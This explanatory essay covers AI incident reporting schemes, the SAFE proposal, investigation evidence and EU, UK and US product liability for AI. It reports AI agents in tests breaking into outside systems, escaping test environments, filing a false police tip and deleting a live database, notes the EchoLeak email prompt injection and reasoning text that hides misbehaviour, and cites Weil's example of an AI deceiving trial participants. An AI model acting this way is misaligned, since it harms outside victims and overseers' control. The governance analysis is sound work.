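*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining three reporting channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents, other people and groups in the field could report voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have a simple channel of their own. One authority would set the minimum contents of a report so that agencies in different sectors collected comparable data. CSET, which published the proposal, had found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. An independent agency would investigate significant AI incidents.

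This combination seems right for the triage tool. The software firm can report what it finds in its logs, a nurse can report a ranking that looked wrong, and a family can report a death that neither the firm nor the nurse connected with the software. But the public may not know where to report. Wei and Heim cite a European survey in which 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. Most complaints about the triage tool would probably reach the hospital, so the scheme depends heavily on the hospital passing them on.

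McGregor's 2026 lessons from the AI Incident Database are less ambitious. Many companies already collect bug reports and user complaints that serve much the same purpose as incident reports. McGregor recommends that company lawyers help turn these records into engineering requirements without adding to the company's legal exposure. McGregor also recommends that governments begin with security incidents, because they have decades of experience in sharing information about software vulnerabilities and companies object less to sharing it. Governments could add other failures once they have the staff and systems to handle them.

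Starting with security is politically realistic, but it would leave cases like the triage patient's until last. The advice to companies has a similar weakness, because a firm that follows it may fix its own product while competitors repeat the mistake, much as United warned only its own pilots in 1974.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

In August 2026 technology companies in the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, proposed a reporting system for AI that borrows from aviation. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped to draft the plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The foundation, which supports open-source software, cites NASA's system as an example of what the industry needs.

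SAFE would confidentially collect reports of AI security incidents and near misses, look for safeguards that keep failing, and publish advice and reusable tests. Reviewers would examine the whole system around a model, including its tools, monitoring and the people who ran it. According to Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026), membership would be open to model developers, deployers, business customers, security researchers, operators of critical infrastructure and cloud companies. Government agencies could join only as observers, without control.

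Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) sets out what members would have to report. The list includes an AI system that enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, one that breaches confidential information, and one that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Members would also report certain near misses. The timetable has five steps:

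- Tell affected organisations as soon as possible.
- Tell customers within 72 hours if their data may credibly have leaked, a deadline that Cybersecurity Dive reports.
- Send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
- Publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where security and legal constraints allow.
- Give an update on repairs within 90 days.

Under the draft, a member must report an incident even if the model or its operator thought the target was simulated, though that belief may explain the incident. Anthropic's three intrusions would therefore qualify, even though Anthropic had thought its tests were offline. The false police tip probably would not, because the model used a public web form and did not break into any system. The triage tool's errors would not qualify either, because SAFE deals with security.

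Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs sees the most value in near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. An agent's failed attempt to cross a boundary does not make the news, but other organisations with similar agents would benefit from knowing about it. Krell also says that the usual channels for reporting software flaws work poorly for agents, because often there is no patch to issue.

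NASA, which runs the reporting system SAFE is modelled on, is a public body with no commercial interest in the reports, whereas SAFE's members would include the companies whose systems fail. Under the draft, SAFE's governance would be independent and no single company would control the findings. Accascina would go further and involve public institutions such as the OECD in defining incidents and distributing the lessons. Accascina also argues that lessons should be public by default, and that the company involved should not be the only judge of whether publishing them is safe.

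The other difference is that SAFE offers no immunity. The alliance hopes the security industry's habit of sharing information about threats will be enough without it. An Nvidia executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but the companies with the most to lose had not agreed to anything. OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined the alliance when it published the draft. In September the alliance's website still listed SAFE as a request for comments (Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*).

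### Whether to protect companies that report

A safe harbour is a rule that shields those who report a failure from some of the legal consequences. The argument for one is that companies will otherwise report less and keep fewer records. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports stayed out of legal proceedings. Wei and Heim also note that firms which fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, in which case a victim's lawyer would find nothing to use even without a safe harbour. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends protecting AI developers from liability that results from taking part in a reporting scheme. For voluntary schemes, it suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they report in good faith.

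One objection to protected reporting is that it hides facts from victims and the public. Manufacturers have already used confidential settlements and court orders to keep defects secret, and a broad safe harbour would give them another way to do so. For example, the triage patient's family might never learn that the software firm had known about the error for months.

A safe harbour could also protect careless companies, since a developer might report each time an AI system escapes its test environment, receive immunity and change nothing. A reader commenting on Accascina's essay doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after the incidents of 2026. The reader adds that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft without the pilot's help, but outsiders usually learn of an AI failure only if the developer tells them. This weakens the case for trusting developers, but it also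 makes their honest reports more valuable.

The effects of protecting reports depend largely on what the protection covers. Since 2005, American law has kept the analyses that hospitals send to patient-safety organisations out of most court cases, but patients' medical records remain available. A similar rule for AI could protect the software firm's frank account of why its tool failed, while leaving the logs, the ranking and the model version open to the family's lawyers. It could waive fines but not compensation, and exclude deliberate or reckless conduct, repeated failures of the same kind, and companies that delay telling the people affected.

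Protected reporting is easiest to start with near misses, because nobody has been harmed and so nobody loses a legal claim. Near misses are also the events that companies have least reason to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic revealed their intrusions in 2026 without any immunity, but those intrusions had outside victims who might have gone public first. If an agent had tried to leave a test environment and failed, nobody outside the company would have known.

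ASRS also protects individuals, while most proposals for AI would protect companies. An engineer who notices that a supposedly sealed test is connected to the internet is in much the same position as a pilot who has strayed into the wrong airspace. Protecting that engineer from dismissal and personal penalties would encourage reporting without excusing the employer. California's SB 53 already forbids retaliation against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, but most near misses are far less serious.

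### Who notices a failure

Reports from people are important because automated monitoring misses many incidents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024 and found that people reported 38.3% of generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other cloud services. Monitors also raised more false alarms for generative-AI services (11% against 3.8%).

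The researchers give two reasons for the gap. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had often adapted their monitors from tools built for ordinary software. Such tools detect when a server stops responding but may miss nonsensical answers from a server that responds promptly, and customers often found the bad answers first.

Most of these incidents were service problems, such as slow responses and failed installations, so the percentage does not apply directly to accidents that hurt people. It also comes from one company and from years when the technology was new. But a wrong answer about chest pain is probably harder for a machine to detect than a slow server, so monitoring may well miss more than 38% of such errors.

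### What an investigator needs

The evidence in an AI accident investigation consists mostly of records, which someone has to decide to keep before anything goes wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts with the possible causes of an incident and identifies the records that could confirm or rule out each one.

The researchers group the causes into three kinds. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, such as its training data or standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as an ambiguous request, a website with hidden commands or more permissions than the job required. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in the agent's behaviour, such as overlooking a warning, misreading it or choosing a bad course of action. The researchers use "cognitive" as a label, without assuming that agents think as people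 do.

| Evidence to keep | What it can show | A case where it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Timed logs of prompts, material read, answers and actions | What information the agent had and what it did with it | An email agent that forwards bank statements |
| Exact model version, settings and history of changes | Whether an update introduced the fault | The flattering GPT-4o update |
| Tool versions, permissions, login details and errors | What the agent could reach | Anthropic's tests with an unnoticed internet connection |
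| Warnings, approvals and records of who was responsible | Who knew about the danger and what they decided | The warning inside OpenAI in May 2026 |

Sidhu and colleagues stress the information in the last row, which technical logs omit. A complete transcript of the attack on Hugging Face would not show why a warning in May failed to prevent it in July. An investigator would need to read the messages between the teams and interview their members.

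The public record of a flaw can leave its cause unclear, as with EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant would leak confidential data without the recipient doing anything. Microsoft corrected the flaw after researchers reported it. The right repair depends on why the assistant obeyed the attacker, but Ezell and colleagues point out that outsiders still cannot tell whether it failed to distinguish the attacker's command from a user's request, or distinguished them and obeyed the command anyway.

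Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text can help an investigator, but it does not always match the process that produced the action, and some training methods can teach a model to leave its misbehaviour out of the text. Investigators should therefore check the written reasoning against what the agent did.

#### How long to keep records

When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept customers' prompts and answers for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Some business customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. OpenAI took more than 30 days to discover the Medicare breach, and Anthropic took more than 30 days to discover the false police tip. Both incidents happened in the companies' own tests, and the records survived. If a customer's agent had done the same, the records might have been deleted before anyone looked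 for them.

Storing logs for longer increases the risk of exposing sensitive information, since they may contain medical questions, passwords or business secrets. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting an edited version in the incident report and holding the full logs for investigators. They would keep records longer where an agent handles money or has access to a user's accounts. This is a reasonable compromise, though Sidhu and colleagues warn that people in a log can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed.

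#### Why a rerun may not reproduce the failure

An agent's work is even harder to reproduce than a language model's answer to a single question, because each step depends on the ones before it. If an agent has a 99% chance of repeating each of 100 steps, it has only a 37% chance of repeating them all. The websites it visited may also have changed, and its first attempt may have altered the files it was working on.

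To rerun an incident under conditions close to the original, an investigator needs the same model version, settings and random seed (the number that starts the computer's random choices), and a copy of the tools as they were before the incident. The copy must be sealed off, or the rerun could cause a second accident. Ezell and colleagues want developers to give investigators access to the model itself in severe cases, at the developer's offices if necessary.

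Even then, an investigator would need about 600 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 200 attempts. Reruns are better for estimating how often a failure happens, and for testing whether a proposed repair reduces that rate, than for proving what happened in a particular incident.

### Failures between agents

Most reporting forms are designed for failures of a single system. Suppose the triage tool passes its rankings to another supplier's agent, which schedules tests. The triage tool gives a patient low priority until a heart tracing comes back, but the scheduling agent postpones tests for low-priority patients. The tracing is never done, and the patient dies of a heart attack.

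Each product did what its supplier had specified. Each supplier could plausibly say that the other's system caused the death, and possibly neither would report it. If both reported it, the statistics could show two deaths. An investigator with only one supplier's logs would find that the supplier's system had made a correct decision given the information it received.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents for this assumption. They cite German petrol stations, where pricing programs reacted to one another and pushed prices up without any agreement between the companies. They want the guidance to recognise that harm can arise from interaction between systems, and to give users, researchers and whistleblowers a way to report it. The EU AI Act may already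 cover such harm, because it includes harm that a system "indirectly" leads to. Clearer guidance might be enough for the hospital case, but it would not help much with petrol prices, which rise without any single event to report.

Their other main example, the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, suggests a practical remedy. Automated trading programs reacted to one another, and American shares lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes before mostly recovering. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation, partly because they had to combine records from many exchanges and firms. They later required the industry to build a common record that follows each order from one firm to the next.

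Agents could have something similar if every log included a shared task number and an accurate time. Sidhu and colleagues note that the memory systems in today's agents may not support this kind of tracing, and that nobody has settled how to count an incident that involves several systems. A simple rule would help a lot in the hospital case. The hospital, which deals with both suppliers, would file one report, and each supplier would add its records without first having to accept that its product was the cause.

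### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026, GovAI, a research organisation, published seven recommendations for reporting by frontier AI developers. That year's incidents involving AI agents provide a rough test of each recommendation.

| Recommendation | What it might have changed in 2026 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Make near-miss reports mandatory | OpenAI might have had to report the agent it found online in May | Too many reports |
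| Cover training, testing and internal use | All the agent incidents described earlier would have been within scope | Developers may test less |
| Require independent investigation of serious events | An outsider could have examined OpenAI's missed warnings | No suitable body exists |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face could have identified the intruder sooner | An agent that escapes its controls may also lose its label |
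| Specify which data developers must preserve | OpenAI might have kept the messages its rebuild erased | Privacy and cost |
| Try out safe harbours | Probably little for the known intrusions, more for near misses | Victims may lose access to facts |
| Require repairs, check them and share the lessons | Anthropic might have checked its own tests before July | Commercial secrecy |

The recommendations to cover tests and preserve data are the easiest to support, since they would cost fairly little and respond directly to what went wrong. The recommendation on near misses depends on a workable definition, and *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) offers one. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a safety case about national security. After release, it would have to report within 24 hours any event that weakened a claim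 in that case. If the developer had claimed that its agents could not reach the internet, it would have to report any agent that did, even if no one was harmed. The definition is precise, but a developer could make fewer claims to have less to report. The scheme also starts only at public release, so it would not have covered the 2026 tests.

Independent investigation would add the most to existing law. GovAI notes that the investigations after the Hugging Face breach were voluntary and left important questions open. It also notes that EU rules do not require an outside investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers. Ortega would give one government agency the power to investigate incidents and order changes across the industry. This would be faster than the American arrangement in aviation, which separates the two powers, but a separate investigator avoids two problems.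 Under a single agency, developers would be talking to the same officials who could later impose costly requirements on them, and the agency might be slow to admit that its own rules had contributed to an accident.

The United States has tried something similar for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022, brought together officials and industry experts to study major attacks. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a breach of government email accounts. But it had no power to demand documents, and in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese attacks on telephone companies. A body investigating AI accidents would need a legal right to logs and staff interviews, and legal protection against the government dissolving it during an investigation.

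Waymo's school bus recall is also good evidence for the recommendation to check repairs. But GovAI's list doesn't include a separate duty to search old records for unnoticed incidents, and several of the 2026 cases came to light through such searches.

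## Who pays: fault, defect and strict liability

Accident victims usually have to sue for compensation, and what they must prove depends on the standard of liability. Under negligence, a firm pays if its carelessness caused the harm. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays if its product had a defect, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Under strict liability in the fullest sense, a firm pays for the harm its activity causes, however careful it was. Lawyers also call product liability strict because victims need not prove carelessness, but victims still have to prove a defect.

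Victims cannot sue the AI system itself. A draft statement on English law by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about discounts for bereaved travellers, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

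### One deletion under three standards

Suppose a freelance translator pays for an AI agent that tidies the files on her computer. The provider updates the agent overnight. The next morning, while clearing out duplicates, the agent deletes two folders that had no duplicates, one containing family records and photographs and the other containing client records. She has no backup.

To win in negligence, she must prove that the provider failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her loss. Perhaps the provider tested the update on 3,000 sample tasks and found no wrong deletions. By the rule of three, that supports a failure rate below one in 1,000, which could still mean up to 100 wrong deletions a day if 100,000 customers each use the agent once a day. Whether a careful firm would have tested more, or made the agent ask before deleting anything, depends partly on what such firms normally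 do, and the industry is too new to have many settled practices. The test records also belong to the provider. If the court decides that the provider took reasonable care, she gets no compensation in negligence.

Under product liability, the provider's conduct matters much less. She must show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that this caused the deletion. A file manager that destroys the only copy of a folder without asking seems a clear case. Her claim would be harder to prove if the agent had asked an ambiguous question and she had clicked "yes".

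Under full strict liability, she would need to prove only that the agent deleted the folders. Courts have traditionally reserved this standard for activities such as blasting with explosives, which are dangerous even when people take care.

| Standard | What the translator must prove | Where AI makes proof hard | Result if the provider was careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness, and that it caused the loss | No agreed level of testing, and the provider holds the records | She gets nothing |
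| Product defect | A lack of expected safety, and that it caused the loss | No agreed error rate, and a cause hidden inside a neural network | She may get compensation |
| Full strict liability | That the agent caused the loss | Showing that the agent did it, and not another program or the user | She gets compensation |

Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) gives two traditional reasons for not requiring proof of fault. Manufacturers can spread a loss through insurance or prices more easily than a consumer can absorb it, and injured people struggle to find out what went wrong inside a company. Both reasons apply strongly to AI.

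Full strict liability has a drawback, though, when software replaces people who also make mistakes. In 1,000 heart attacks, the triage tool ranks two too low and nurses working alone miss five. The software firm would have to pay for any harm from both errors. A hospital that relied on nurses would pay only for the misses a court considered careless, perhaps one of the five. The safer method would then cost more in compensation, which is a good reason to keep some test of defect for products like this.

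### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

EU law uses the defect standard. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

Under the new rules, software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially, but a firm that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

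Under the Directive, information is not a product, so there is some doubt about whether developers are liable for harm caused by a chatbot's answers. If a chatbot tells someone having a heart attack to stay at home, the developer could argue that the harm came from information, as it might from a bad medical book. The family could reply that the software that produced the answer was defective. The family's argument seems stronger, because the Directive expressly covers AI systems and a chatbot's main function is to produce answers, but courts will have to decide.

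#### Updates and supply chains

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The manufacturer now loses this defence if the defect comes from software under its control, including an update or a missing safety update. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. The translator's provider therefore could not defend itself by proving that last month's version was safe.

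The triage firm is more exposed because another company controls the language model it uses. A manufacturer is treated as controlling updates that others make with its authorisation or consent. By building its tool on a model that changes, the firm has arguably consented to the changes, so it could be liable for a change it did not know about. It therefore has a strong reason to insist that its contract require advance notice of changes.

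The patient's family could also claim the full amount from the model's developer, as the manufacturer of a component, if a defect in the model made the tool defective. The developer would not be liable if it proved that the defect came from the tool's design, for example because the tool used a model that was never suitable for ranking emergency patients. The hospital is not liable under the Directive unless it takes on a manufacturer's role, such as by substantially modifying the tool.

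Disclaimers give manufacturers little protection. A contract cannot limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, and listing every conceivable side effect does not make a dangerous product safe. The court also considers reasonably foreseeable use, including some misuse. If a nurse predictably uses the triage tool for a fifteen-year-old, the firm could not rely solely on having stated that the tool was for adults.

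#### Help with proof

A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must then presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

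If the product is defective and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that the product is likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm. Claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

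The translator could probably call the deletion an obvious malfunction, although the law firm Jones Day points out that the Directive does not define the phrase. The patient's family would have more trouble, because one missed heart attack does not prove a defect. They would need the tool's record across many patients, so disclosure would help them more than the presumptions would.

Disclosure covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. If a provider routinely deletes its logs after 30 days and the victim sues after six months, there may be nothing left to hand over. A law that requires logs would solve much of this problem, because the European Parliament and Council say courts should presume a product defective if it lacks legally required logging. But the AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest, so until then victims will presumably have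 to rely on other laws.

Providers also keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control. AI developers may often try to use it, since they cannot predict everything a neural network will do. It should rarely succeed for familiar failures. After the Replit agent deleted a live database in 2025, no provider could plausibly claim that the risk of an agent deleting data was undiscoverable. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

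#### What the Directive leaves out

Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Data used even partly for work is excluded, although a car used for both work and family trips is covered. The translator could therefore recover the value of her family folder but not of her client records. If she could restore the family folder from a free backup, she might have no financial loss to claim for.

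| Event | Does the Directive cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The triage tool ranks a heart attack too low and the patient dies | Yes, if the tool was defective | Death is a listed harm |
| An agent deletes a company's customer database | No | The victim is a company and the data is professional |
| A hidden message tricks an agent into forwarding bank statements | Not by itself | Data-protection law deals with leaks |
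| Recruitment software puts women at the bottom | Not by itself | Discrimination is not a listed harm |
| Models under test break into Hugging Face | No | The victim is a company |

If an attacker had instead used a hidden message to trick the translator's agent into deleting her photographs, the attacker's involvement would not have reduced the provider's liability for a defect.

Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) concludes that software sold purely between businesses falls largely outside the regime. If an AI agent deletes a company's database, the company will usually have to rely on its contract, which may cap the provider's liability at a few months' fees.

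A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered some of what is missing. The European Commission put it forward in 2022 for claims based on fault, which can be brought against a deployer like the hospital and can concern harms such as discrimination. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to what the AI did. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). A patient who wants to sue the hospital for relying on a bad tool must therefore use national law, and any help with obtaining or presenting evidence depends on that law.

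#### National laws

Each EU country has to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished in early November, with 12 countries under way and 13 showing no significant progress. Germany had also finished by then, because it published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, although its government expected to meet the deadline (Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026)).

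The delay matters to victims because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. In a country that has missed the deadline, judges must interpret the old law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite it. A victim who loses money because of the delay may have a claim against the state, but such claims are slow.

The national laws also differ, though the Directive is supposed to make them uniform. Eversheds Sutherland report that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which makes the rule easier for claimants to use. According to Jones Day, Finland's draft also rejected the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Sweden and Germany planned to keep it. German courts can order disclosure from companies that have not been sued. This could be very useful in AI cases, because the family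 of the triage patient could get the model developer's records while suing only the software firm. The developer could still refuse to reveal trade secrets, and its refusal would not create a presumption against the software firm.

### Reform in Britain

Britain still has the product liability regime it adopted in 1987 under the older European rules, which lawmakers wrote for physical goods. In October 2026 the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, proposed extending the regime to software and AI systems, however a company delivers them. The proposals would also compensate people for destroyed data and, in some cases, require courts to presume that a product was defective. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and the commission expects to publish final recommendations late that year (Law Commission's *Product liability*), so no new law is imminent.

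Some of the proposals go further than the EU's and would expressly treat design features of online platforms, such as recommendation algorithms and endless scrolling, as products (Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026)). The commission also asks whether an AI model should count as a product separately from the system around it. If it did, the triage patient's family could more easily sue the language model's developer.

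The most original idea would give the defendant a choice when evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain, according to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026). The defendant could accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50% and open to adjustment by the court, or take on the burden of disproving it. Suppose a claim is worth £100,000 and only the defect is in dispute. A provider with a 70% chance of disproving the defect would fight, because it would expect to pay £30,000 that way and £50,000 by accepting. With a chance below 50%, it would accept. The rule would encourage a provider that knows its product is defective to settle early, but for half the damages. Victims with good cases might prefer the EU's approach, where a provider that cannot rebut a presumption of defect pays full compensation.

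### American courts

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and judges have disagreed about whether software is a product. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that an algorithm New Jersey used to help decide which defendants to release before trial was not a product under the state's law. The court reasoned that the algorithm was not sold commercially and that it supplied information and guidance, which courts have long treated differently from goods.

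A federal judge in Florida reached the opposite result in 2025. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The judge let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and it does not bind other judges.

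This distinction would help the translator, because deleting a folder is something the agent does, not an idea it expresses. It helps much less when the harm comes from what a chatbot tells someone. The translator's claim might still be barred, though, because many states do not allow negligence or product claims for purely financial loss and leave such losses to contract law.

The issue hardly arises when the software is part of a physical product. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a crash in which a car using its Autopilot driver assistance killed a woman and seriously injured her boyfriend. The driver had looked away to pick up a phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish and deter. The Directive provides only for compensation, so European courts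 could not award punitive damages under it.

### Firms that cannot pay

Every standard of liability is less effective when the harm exceeds the firm's assets. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof, and Steven Shavell analysed this situation in a 1986 paper, *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

Suppose an AI company has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does €1 billion of damage. A precaution that costs €2 million a year would cut the chance to 0.5%. It would prevent 0.005 × €1 billion = €5 million of expected harm a year, so society would gain a net €3 million. But a company with only €100 million cannot lose more than that, whatever a court orders. The precaution would save the company an expected 0.005 × €100 million = €0.5 million a year, a quarter of what it costs, so the company doesn't take it.

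| What the company can lose | Yearly saving from the precaution | Saving minus the €2 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| €1 billion | €5 million | €3 million |
| €400 million | €2 million | Zero |
| €100 million | €0.5 million | −€1.5 million |

In this example, liability works as long as the company has more than €400 million at stake. The largest AI developers do, so liability may influence them fairly well for accidents of this size. The firms that build agents and triage tools on top of their models often have less, and a large company can put a risky product in a small subsidiary. If a catastrophe costs trillions, every company is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages.

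The Directive does little about this. It forbids national caps on compensation, but victims still cannot collect more than the firm can pay. It allows but does not require countries to set up funds for victims of insolvent firms. According to A&O Shearman, Germany's parliament has asked the government to examine a privately financed fund and compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers. A fund would help victims, but it would not make the company in the example buy the precaution unless riskier firms paid more into it.

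### Weil's case for punitive damages

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a more radical answer in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wants courts to treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable for the harm it causes. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the developer failed to take a known precaution, but seldom whether it should have invented a better one or released the system at all. Under strict liability, the developer would have to consider those questions itself because it would pay for all the harm.

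Strict liability cannot deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or leave nobody to sue. Weil calls such risks uninsurable and proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been much worse. The damages would reflect the catastrophe that the developer risked. In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a drug trial deceives or coerces people into taking part. The injuries would be limited, but the case would show that the system would deceive people to reach its goal.

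For example, suppose the flaw behind the €100 million company's 1% annual risk of a €1 billion accident also creates a 10% annual risk of a €10 million accident, and the €2 million precaution halves both risks. With ordinary damages, the precaution saves the company €0.5 million a year on each kind of accident. The total of €1 million is less than the precaution costs, so the company still declines it. The company could not pay €900 million of the damages for a large accident, which at 1% a year is an expected €9 million. To recover this through the small accidents, a court would add €90 million to the damages for each, because 10% of €90 million is €9 million. A small accident then costs the company €100 million, which it can just about pay. The precaution now saves it €5 million a year on small accidents and €0.5 million on large ones, so it buys the precaution.

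This depends on the court getting the numbers roughly right. If the court put the yearly chance of the large accident at 0.1% instead of 1%, it would add only €9 million to each small accident. The precaution would then save the company €1.45 million a year, less than it costs, so the company would decline it again. Experts' estimates for AI catastrophes differ by far more than a factor of ten, and juries would have to choose between them.

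American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and has ruled that juries may not use them to punish a company for harm to people outside the case. The award in the example is nine times the compensation, just inside the usual range, but a realistic charge for a worldwide catastrophe would be far outside it. American courts also normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages. Weil would drop that requirement, so the idea probably needs legislation.

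The method also fails if no smaller accidents precede a catastrophe, because courts would have no earlier case in which to award the damages. It would also give developers another reason to hide small accidents, which strengthens the case for some kind of safe harbour. Weil is still right that a minor accident can reveal a much larger risk, which ordinary compensation ignores. But a regulator with access to the developer's tests seems better able than a jury to estimate that risk.

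In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes that the government insure AI developers against catastrophes and charge them a fee based on experts' estimates of the risk. The estimates would still be uncertain, but developers would pay every year, even if nothing had gone wrong.

### The nuclear model

Nuclear power posed the same problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst possible accident and suppliers would not build reactors without protection from lawsuits. Governments responded with a special system, and the EU's new Directive leaves nuclear accidents to it where international conventions apply. It has four main parts:

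- The operator of the plant is liable without proof of fault, and under the international conventions nobody else is.
- The operator must carry insurance or another financial guarantee.
- Many countries cap the operator's liability.
- The state may pay some or all of what remains.

Under the American version, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, victims can sue parties other than the operator, but the operator's coverage pays the damages no matter who is liable. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute, up to about $16 billion in total. After that, Congress decides what to do. Because every owner would pay for a serious accident at any plant, each has a reason to care how safely the others operate.

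In another 2024 paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout argued that developers of the most advanced AI models should have similar liability for catastrophes, which would be strict, exclusive, limited in amount and backed by compulsory insurance. Hatz includes this work among those that use nuclear power as a precedent for AI.

Compulsory insurance is the most useful part to copy. In the example above, it would let victims recover their losses even though the company has only €100 million. A liability cap can still leave an incentive to take precautions, as long as the company or its insurer has enough money at stake. With any cap above €400 million, the €2 million precaution would still be worthwhile if the insurer lowered the premium in return.

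The nuclear rule of making one party liable is harder to copy for AI. A nuclear plant has a licensed operator who controls the whole site. The triage tool has a model developer, a software firm and a hospital, and any of them might have prevented the patient's death. If only the model developer had to pay, the software firm would have less reason to test the tool and the hospital would have less reason to train its nurses. Trout's version avoids most of this problem because it applies only to catastrophes and leaves other accidents to ordinary law. The nuclear rule fits best when an agent escapes from its developer's own tests, since the developer controls the test much as an operator controls a plant.

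The required cover can also be far too small. Japan required the owner of the Fukushima plant to have cover of 120 billion yen, but compensation after the 2011 accident has exceeded 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times as much. Although Japanese law did not cap the owner's liability, the company ran out of money and could pay only with financing arranged by the state.

### How insurers treat AI

An insurer sets a premium by estimating how often a loss occurs and how much it costs. For AI it has few past claims to go on, and each new version of a model makes those claims less relevant. It also has to plan for many losses at once. If failures of the triage tool cost €1 million each, an insurer of the 1,000 hospitals described earlier would pay €1 million a month on average. It would rarely pay more than a few million in one month if the hospitals' tools were independent, but if they shared a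 model, it would need €1 billion ready for the month when every hospital's tool fails.

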